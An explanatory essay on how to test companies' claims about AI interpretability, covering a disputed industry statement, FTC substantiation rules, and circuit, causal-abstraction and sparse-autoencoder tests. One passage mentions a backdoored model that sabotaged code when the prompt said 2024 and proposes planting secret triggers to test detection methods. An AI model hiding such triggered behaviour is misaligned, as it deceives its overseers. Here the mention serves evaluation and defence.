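A real statement to practise on comes from written evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The firm was answering people who call for AI safety rules because, they say, the logic behind a model's conclusions is not transparent. It replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", as quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, and presented this as a guarantee of the integrity of open-source models. The firm had made the same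 claim in a 2023 briefing to the US president.

Most of the six details are missing. The sentence names no model, no method and no result. Taken at its word, it implies at least four propositions:

1. A method already exists that reveals the logic behind a model's conclusions.
2. The method works on AI models in general, including the largest.
3. It works for their conclusions in general, and not only for a few that researchers have selected.
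4. Because of this method, one can be sure of the integrity of open-source models.

A weak version of the first proposition was true. By 2023 researchers had traced some behaviours in some networks, such as the pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. The next two propositions are universal, so one counterexample refutes both. Bricken and colleagues gave one that year when they described a single-layer transformer, vastly smaller than commercial models, as a model they profoundly did not understand.

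The claim about integrity cannot be tested until someone defines "integrity". If it means that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour, testers can check the method directly by training a model to misbehave on a secret trigger, giving it to whoever has the method, and seeing whether they find the trigger. The model that sabotaged code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would be suitable. Passing once would show that the method can find such a trigger, but would fall far short of guaranteeing that a model has none.

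In the table's terms, the firm claimed to explain every behaviour of every model, but the published evidence covered some causal parts of a few behaviours. A more charitable reading, that anybody can download an open-source model and inspect it, fits the sentence poorly because the firm wrote about the logic behind a model's conclusions, not access to its weights.

Researchers objected at once. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, is likely to be hostile to the firm, so the concessions it reports from the statement's supporters are stronger evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had told the US Senate the same thing, acknowledged when pressed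 that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee does not seem to have adopted the claim either. Its *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) cites the firm's evidence on other matters, but reports that people typically call the process behind a model's answers a "black box" because they cannot always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. More than a year later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the heads of the largest AI companies still agreed with that description.

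### Who can run the tests, and on what

An outsider with only the ordinary interface can check whether a predictive tool forecasts the model's replies, whether an explanation holds on prompts that its makers never tried, and whether rewording an input changes the answer in the way the explanation implies. If the interface also returns the probabilities of possible tokens, they can detect effects too small to change the reply. These tests can refute a causal explanation by showing that its predictions are wrong, but they can't confirm that the causes are where the company says they are.

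Ablation, patching and any comparison of intermediate steps require access to the model's internals. If the model's weights are public, testers can download them and need only the explanation from the company. If the weights are secret, the company can keep them on its own machines and let testers request activations and interventions remotely. Testers then rely on the company's software to run the requests as specified, but they can partly check this by including requests whose results they know in advance. For example, replacing an activation with itself should not change the model's output, and setting a whole layer's output to zero for every token should usually change it a lot.

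A company may legitimately refuse to publish its trade secrets, but they are a poor reason to refuse testing, because the two sides can agree on a procedure that reveals little. Before the test, the company freezes the model, the explanation and any software needed to apply it, and gives the tester a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the company cannot change the explanation undetected after seeing the test inputs. The tester prepares inputs the company has not seen and uses them only once, because a company that can try repeatedly will gradually fit its product to the test.

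Both sides should also write down the passing score before the test. The imaginary company promises that readers will pick the right email 90% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, a method that truly achieves 90% can score about two percentage points higher or lower by chance, so the two sides should agree whether 89% is a pass. If they wait until the results are in, each will have a reason to prefer a different answer.

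Somebody other than the company should choose the inputs, run the test and report the result. The company may have to pay for this work, which doesn't make the result worthless. But if the contract lets the company suppress bad results, the published ones are nearly worthless, because readers will see only the good ones. To test a claim of readability, the tester must also be free to show the explanation to independent readers, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If a company allows none of this, a buyer can still rely on whatever can be confirmed through the ordinary interface, but should treat the rest as unproven.

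### What advertising law already requires

The US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on substantiation (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. The rule also covers implied claims if the ad can reasonably be read as making them. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If an ad mentions no particular level of support, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

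A company that advertises first and runs its experiments later has broken the rule even if the experiments succeed, although the FTC may then decide that the case isn't worth pursuing. The standard is higher for claims about a product's safety features, for which the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". A company that sells interpretability as a way to make a model safe might well fall under that standard, though the FTC didn't write the notice with such products in mind.

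Vague boasts are exempt. ANA (2024), a training text from the US advertisers' association, defines "puffery" as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure, and warns that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. For example, "Transparent AI you can trust" may be puffery on a billboard but looks more like an objective claim beside a chart of labelled neurons in a technical brochure.

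The nearest precedent is probably the FTC's 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. In the terms used above, the accuracy claim failed on the range of inputs it covered.

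MLex's *Workado settles with US FTC over AI detection claims* (2025) reported the proposed settlement on April 28, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to August 28. The FTC approved it 3–0. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations or on how much testing would have been enough.

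According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has since taken a "dual approach" in which it has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that allegedly deceive consumers about it. The advertising industry's own review body has similar concerns. It has no legal power, but its decisions are public. One of its recurring complaints, according to another Holland & Knight (2026) briefing, is about demonstrations that imply a level of performance the AI cannot consistently deliver. Showing buyers a handful of well-chosen features could mislead them in the same way.

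Workado's 98% was a claim about outputs, so anyone with texts of known authorship could check it. Applying the precedent to a claim about a model's internal causes would be harder. The FTC's order defines competent and reliable scientific evidence partly by whether the profession generally accepts that the methods give accurate results, and interpretability researchers have not yet agreed which of their own tests do. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects that evidence for AI performance claims will have to include how a model was trained and tested, but considers the standards still in development.

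## Testing whether the explanation matches what the model computes

Interpretability researchers have not settled which tests prove an explanation right, but most of their tests rest on one idea. If an explanation names the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, it also implies what will happen when someone changes those parts. A tester can make the change and see. The procedure has four steps:

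1. State the hypothesis: which parts matter, what each one computes, and what result would count against it.
2. Choose a behaviour, a number that measures it, and inputs that nobody used to find the explanation.
3. Intervene on the parts while the model runs.
4. Compare the result with the prediction, and with the same intervention on parts that should not matter.

Whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour can depend on the inputs used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that an automatic method found in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A circuit found using an even mixture of two tasks reproduced the model's behaviour on both, but a circuit found using only one of the tasks did not.

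### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use this example to check new methods. In the study, the model has to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The measure is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

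In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They assigned these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the "name movers", attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

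To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that use the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes the information about which name is repeated. They left the feed-forward blocks running, so the test covers only the attention heads, even though the model cannot do the task at all without the feed-forward blocks after the first layer.

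Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for that of the circuit. Faithfulness is how close the two are:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%

A circuit can score well on this measure and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Someone who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For every set K of parts in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model equally, so this score should be small:

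incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example of the two identical circuits, let K be the whole circuit that the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still answers correctly, so the score is large.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads and then whole groups, such as all the name movers, and every score was small. But when they searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, they found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). With those sets removed, the circuit does not predict how the model will behave.

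They had already found one reason why completeness is hard to achieve. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally behave differently began to copy the name. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every part v to make a difference. For each v there should be some set K for which this score is high:

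minimality(v) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every part passed, though for some of them the difference was only about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that lower the right answer's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, or about 97% faithfulness, which was better than the more complete circuit's result. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but searching for the worst set to remove gave similarly bad scores for both circuits.

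If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as the researchers proposed, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such passages without knowing about the circuit. Even so, this result is better evidence for the proposed algorithm than the 87% score, because a different algorithm could have scored the same on the original sentences.

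### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what information it carries. Researchers test that with an interchange intervention. They write their hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, then make the same change in the algorithm and in the model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of a hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers as children do at school, with a variable that stores whether to carry a one.

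1. Run the model on 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and save the activations that supposedly store the carry.
3. Run 17 + 25 again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With a carry of 0, it gives 32.

If the model also answers 32, the result supports the hypothesis. If it still answers 42, the activations have no effect on the carry. And if it answers 77, they probably hold the whole sum. The tester repeats this for many pairs of inputs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy:

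accuracy = pairs on which model and algorithm give the same output / all pairs tested

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind the test. It requires a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same state as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

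A variable seldom sits in one neuron, so researchers need a map from the algorithm's variables to the model's activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation vector so that a few coordinates of the rotated vector hold the variable. The software replaces those coordinates with their values from a second input, rotates the vector back and lets the model continue. Training adjusts the rotation until the model's outputs match those of the algorithm after the same swap. The researcher then measures how often the outputs match on new pairs of inputs.

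Mueller and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1 8B answers multiple-choice questions by first computing the position of the right option and then retrieving its letter. On easy science questions, their search for these two variables reached 84% accuracy for the position and 99% for the letter, each at the best layer. For the carry variable used when adding numbers, it reached only 65%. The lower score could mean either that the model doesn't add with a single carry variable or that the method failed to find it.

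### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once by replacing the model's activations with others that the explanation implies should work equally well. Suppose the explanation is that a certain head's output depends only on the position of the repeated name. The tester replaces that output with one from a different sentence in which the repeated name has the same position. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive activations from randomly chosen sentences. The tester works backwards from the model's output, making these replacements in the inputs to each part, then in the inputs to those, until every activation has a replacement. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

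Wang and colleagues ran a similar small test. They replaced the outputs of the heads that detect the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the next group of heads in the chain. When the sentences implied a different position, it was at least 88%. This supports the view that the heads pass on a position rather than the name itself.

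The full causal scrubbing procedure has to treat every path from input to output separately, because the same head may need different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the procedure takes a lot of computation, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes such tests as often intractable. A company that reports causal scrubbing on a large model has probably tested a simplified version of the network, and should say how it simplified it.

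### Scores that change with the type of ablation

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit depends on how the ablation was done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to replace a component's whole output or only its connection to one other component, and whether to do so at every token or only at selected ones. Seven well-known studies each used a different combination.

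For the same circuit, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, and a negative score means it favors the wrong name. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed replaces only the connections that the circuit leaves out, at the token positions it specifies. Its median score was well over 100%.

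The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. The real circuit had a good average score, but its scores on some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, and on many prompts it did not behave like the model.

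Some of these choices change what the test measures. Setting the other heads to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to supply that information to pass. Replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences leaves it in place. Testers should choose the ablation that fits the claim, describe it exactly and report the worst cases along with the average. If a company describes its circuit as a set of connections, the test should keep only those connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping all the outgoing connections of the chosen components instead can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

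Even when the ablation is described, the parts that remain receive inputs unlike those in the working model, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the faithfulness score favoured the one that agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found for four language tasks, the score favoured the circuit that agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. For edited versions of the indirect-object circuit, this happened in 6.1% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, 19.5% when they were zeros and 24.7% when they were averages.

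Geng and colleagues then restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, and the better circuit now scored higher in 96 of them. They had selected these cases, so the 96% does not apply to all such errors. Their measure of which circuit is better also comes from an ablated model and may share some of the distortion. Still, a buyer comparing two explanations should not rely on a small difference in faithfulness, and should ask whether the ranking stays the same under a different ablation.

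### Patches that activate dormant pathways

Researchers often prefer to patch in activations from another input because the model produces those values itself. This argument is weaker when they patch only one direction within an activation vector, as in distributed alignment search, because the resulting vector mixes two runs and may be one the model never produces.

Three activations are enough to show what can go wrong. Imagine a network that copies its input x to its output. Activation a equals x, but no later part uses it. Activation b is always 0, although a later part would use it if it were not. Activation c equals x and carries the answer:

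output = 2b + c

With an input of 1, the activations (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a search picks the direction that combines a and b equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. Patching that direction from the second run into the first raises the sum by 4, split evenly between a and b, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 4 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. In the unpatched network, c carries the whole answer. The patch works only because it activates b, a dormant pathway, but its success makes a and b appear to carry the answer.

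Aleksandar Makelov and his co-authors raised this problem in 2023, and Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), part of the reply was that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think stating what the explanation is for resolves the dispute. This seems right for a customer who only wants a working way to control the model, but it doesn't help a customer whose supplier has promised to show how the model normally reaches its answers.

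The toy network also suggests two checks. The first is to patch all of a and b rather than just one direction through them. This gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the apparent effect disappears. The second is to compare the patched activations with those from ordinary inputs, where b is never 2.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

A passing score is weaker evidence if rival explanations would have passed too. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 different ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

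One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. Both algorithms got perfect scores on the interchange test, in a total of 159 placements. In further experiments, no network had exactly one circuit reading, and widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000.

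The totals overstate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with spare capacity may contain two copies. Networks they trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, so the problem may be smaller in language models, which learn a vast number of tasks. But nobody has shown that it goes away in large models.

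Makou and colleagues searched for the circuits that five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, use to continue a repeated sequence. They ran an automatic search three times on each group of tokens, from rare to common. The 75 resulting circuits had different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for different token groups. Connections found with only one group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections common to most of the groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had chosen differently among connections that could substitute for one another. The researchers did not examine individual token positions or features within a component, where differences could remain.

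They propose repeating the search, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other groups of inputs before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms. Conflicting algorithms are a more serious problem, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest requiring a causal justification for the parts that an explanation leaves out, and using several criteria together. Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a reader should be able to reconstruct what each component computes from its explanation, to within a stated error.

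A buyer can ask the company for the best rival explanation it considered and for an experiment on which that explanation and the company's own made different predictions.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which assumes that the model stores each variable along straight directions. Some variables may not be stored that way, so it is tempting to allow curved, non-linear maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

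- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always give different activations at each layer;
- some activation at each layer can produce any given output;
- the algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

If the activations still identify the input, a powerful enough map can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and write back whatever activation makes the network give the required answer.

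Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their hypothesis about the indirect-object task had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They measured this on held-out examples, so an ordinary split between training and test data does not prevent the problem. Rotations came close to a perfect score only after the model had been trained.

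No remedy is fully satisfactory. Allowing only linear maps blocks the trick but will miss any variable that the model stores in another form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They compare the problem to an old, unresolved debate about probes, in which researchers proposed reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, or measuring how much a probe could memorise. For a commercial claim, the sensible default is a linear map, fixed in advance. If a company needs a more complex map, it should show how the score rises with complexity and what the same map scores on an untrained network.

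### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

Results from different papers are hard to compare when each paper can choose its own tasks, pairs of inputs and scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes all three. Mueller and colleagues built it around identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using four public models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers submit their results to a leaderboard, which scores them on private test data. For the indirect-object task, these data include names absent from the public examples.

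One track is about finding circuits. Its faithfulness formula improves on the simple ratio by subtracting the score of a model in which everything is ablated:

f = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Here m is the logit difference. If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 1, a circuit at 3.10 in a model at 3.56 would score 2.10 / 2.56, or 82%, rather than 87%.

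The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots f against size. The other track tests whether a method can locate a variable such as the carry.

| Score | What it measures | Best value | Leading methods in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit performance ratio (CPR) | Area under the curve of f | As high as possible | EAP-IG; later, a combination of four methods |
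| Circuit–model distance (CMD) | Area between the curve and f = 1 | 0 | EAP-IG; later, a method that drops unstable connections |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | How often swapping a variable has the predicted effect | 100% | Distributed alignment search; later, extensions of it |

EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output, which is much faster than actually patching them all. On Llama-3.1 8B, the circuits it found had a distance score of about 0.01 for indirect objects and 0.22 for the harder science questions, compared with roughly 0.74 for random circuits.

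CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit explains the model. CPR can be high because a circuit does the task better than the model. One EAP-IG result was 3.20, whereas matching the model at every size would give about 1. Both scores reveal little about small circuits, because they weight all sizes evenly and so give four-fifths of the weight to circuits with more than a fifth of the connections. Someone who has been promised a compact explanation should ask for f at the promised size.

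In the other track, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. Distributed alignment search did best, but it has an advantage because it trains on the hypothesis the benchmark tests.

A follow-up competition in 2025 raised the scores. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of four methods had the strongest CPR results, while a team that discarded connections with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD. But on simple multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, that team's method scored 0.45, worse than a basic method's 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". In the variable track, one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search and raised the average accuracy of finding where Llama-3.1 represents a city's country from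 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues ask for further checks that such methods find variables the model really uses, for the reason Sutter and colleagues gave.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the circuit track to compare RelP, a newer attribution method, with the earlier leaders. A larger gap is that existing circuit benchmarks score whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone describes their function correctly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores descriptions written by AI agents.

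A high place on a leaderboard is evidence that a method works well on a few standard tasks, but a customer's prompts may be quite different. Until recently, testing circuits on one's own data meant combining code from several research projects and writing the paired inputs by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, turns a spreadsheet of questions and answers into such a test and runs it on models with billions of parameters. A buyer with access to the weights can therefore ask for results on the prompts they care about.

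## Controls and coverage: ruling out results the method produces by itself

An explanation can look convincing on a customer's own prompts because the method makes almost anything look orderly. A sparse autoencoder always returns a list of features, and a language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a phrase. A readable list is therefore weak evidence about what the model being studied computes. A tester can run the same method on a network with little to find, such as an untrained one, and compare the results to see how much comes from the model. Even a result that passes this test may cover only a small part of the model, so the tester also has to measure what it leaves out.

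### How language models write and grade descriptions

An autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, and most later work follows their approach. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to autoencoders:

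1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a description.
3. Give the description to a scorer, which is also a language model, and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

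For example, one feature was active on "retreat", "circle back" and "go back-to", and the explainer described it as responding to words for movement or change, often involving a return.

The scorer's task can take several forms. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. In detection, it classifies whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marks are in the right places. Detection and fuzzing cost less than a fifth as much to run as simulation. Their scores can also differ, because a description that names the right words but the wrong contexts may score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

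The choice of passages also affects the description. When given only the passages with the strongest activations, the explainer wrote narrow descriptions that missed many passages with weaker activations. A company that also grades its descriptions only on passages with the strongest activations will not notice the problem.

All three scores measure only how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Testing what the feature does requires an intervention. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the passages that activate it have no simple description. They therefore proposed another score. To compute it, they activate a feature while the model writes and check whether the scorer assigns the description a higher probability given the resulting text.

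### Why most predicted firings can be false

Detection tests often use equal numbers of passages where a feature is active and where it is inactive, but features are seldom active in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical autoencoder feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts.

Take a more generous case, a unit that fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages. Suppose its description is 95% sensitive, meaning that the scorer predicts 95% of the real firings, and 95% specific, meaning that the scorer correctly predicts silence for 95% of the passages where the unit is silent. In a million passages:

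- the unit fires in 1,000, and the scorer predicts 950 of these;
- the unit is silent in 999,000, and the scorer wrongly predicts a firing in 49,950 of these.

share of predicted firings that are real = 950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

On a balanced test, 95% of the predicted firings would have been real.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If a product displays the label only when the unit fires, the label will fit the text about 95% of the time, and the false predictions do no harm. But if the company says that the unit detects refund requests, the false predictions are a problem, because the unit doesn't fire on 98% of the passages that seem to contain one. Either the description is too broad or the unit misses most refund requests.

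Half of the predicted firings would be real only if the scorer raised a false alarm on no more than about 0.1% of silent passages. A tester would need about 3,000 silent passages without a false alarm to support that figure, by the 3/n rule for error rates. Paulo and colleagues used 100 silent passages per feature when they compared ways of writing descriptions, which is enough to rank methods but not to establish a rate that low. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity, the specificity and how often the unit fires in ordinary text, which are enough to repeat the calculation. The silent passages should include near misses, such as emails that mention refunds without asking for one.

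### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Suppose the descriptions score well even so. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They used the Pythia models, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

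- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals in each matrix;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained token vectors and its final output matrix;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that no word looked the same twice.

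The autoencoders learned from 100 million tokens of web text. Each had 64 times as many features as the running vector has entries, with 32 active at a time. For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score them, mainly by fuzzing. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

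In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. Trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The results for trained and random models remained similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens and when they varied the number of features.

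A transformer with random weights still gives every word its own consistent vector, and its random matrices turn that vector into another consistent vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "papers" in an untrained network. The description "the word papers" is correct and scores well, but it describes the input text rather than anything learned in training. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

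What did distinguish the trained models was how many different tokens activated a feature. Let pᵢ be the share of a feature's total activation, in its strongest passages, that falls on token i. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in randomised models. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness and is more informative alongside the description score, because the noise control's features also had high entropy but their descriptions scored badly.

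Heap and colleagues' result means that an average description score, however high, can't show that an autoencoder's features reflect learned computation, though they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A company that quotes such a score should run the same procedure on a randomised copy of its model, which takes little more than training the autoencoder a second time. It should also report how many features respond to something other than a single word.

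### Random directions inside a trained model

A tester can instead keep the trained model and randomise parts of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they randomised every feature's direction, froze it, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they randomised and froze the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training but had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

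The soft-frozen autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. Their descriptions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. When a simple classifier used a single feature to recognise a concept such as sentiment, its accuracy was 0.69 against 0.72. On a causal editing test, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test copies feature values from one city to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

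Random directions are not as good as learned ones. Keeping a direction within 37 degrees of its starting point, a cosine of 0.8, still leaves plenty of room for learning. It can reach a cosine of 0.6 with some useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner control, and they did worse. With fixed directions, the causal editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Fixed directions still achieve most of the score, so a company's score of 0.72 is much weaker evidence than it appears. The difference between that score and the frozen version's shows how much training the directions added.

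Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss the rare features, which may be the ones a safety auditor is looking for.

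### Shuffled labels, unfamiliar text and a random sample

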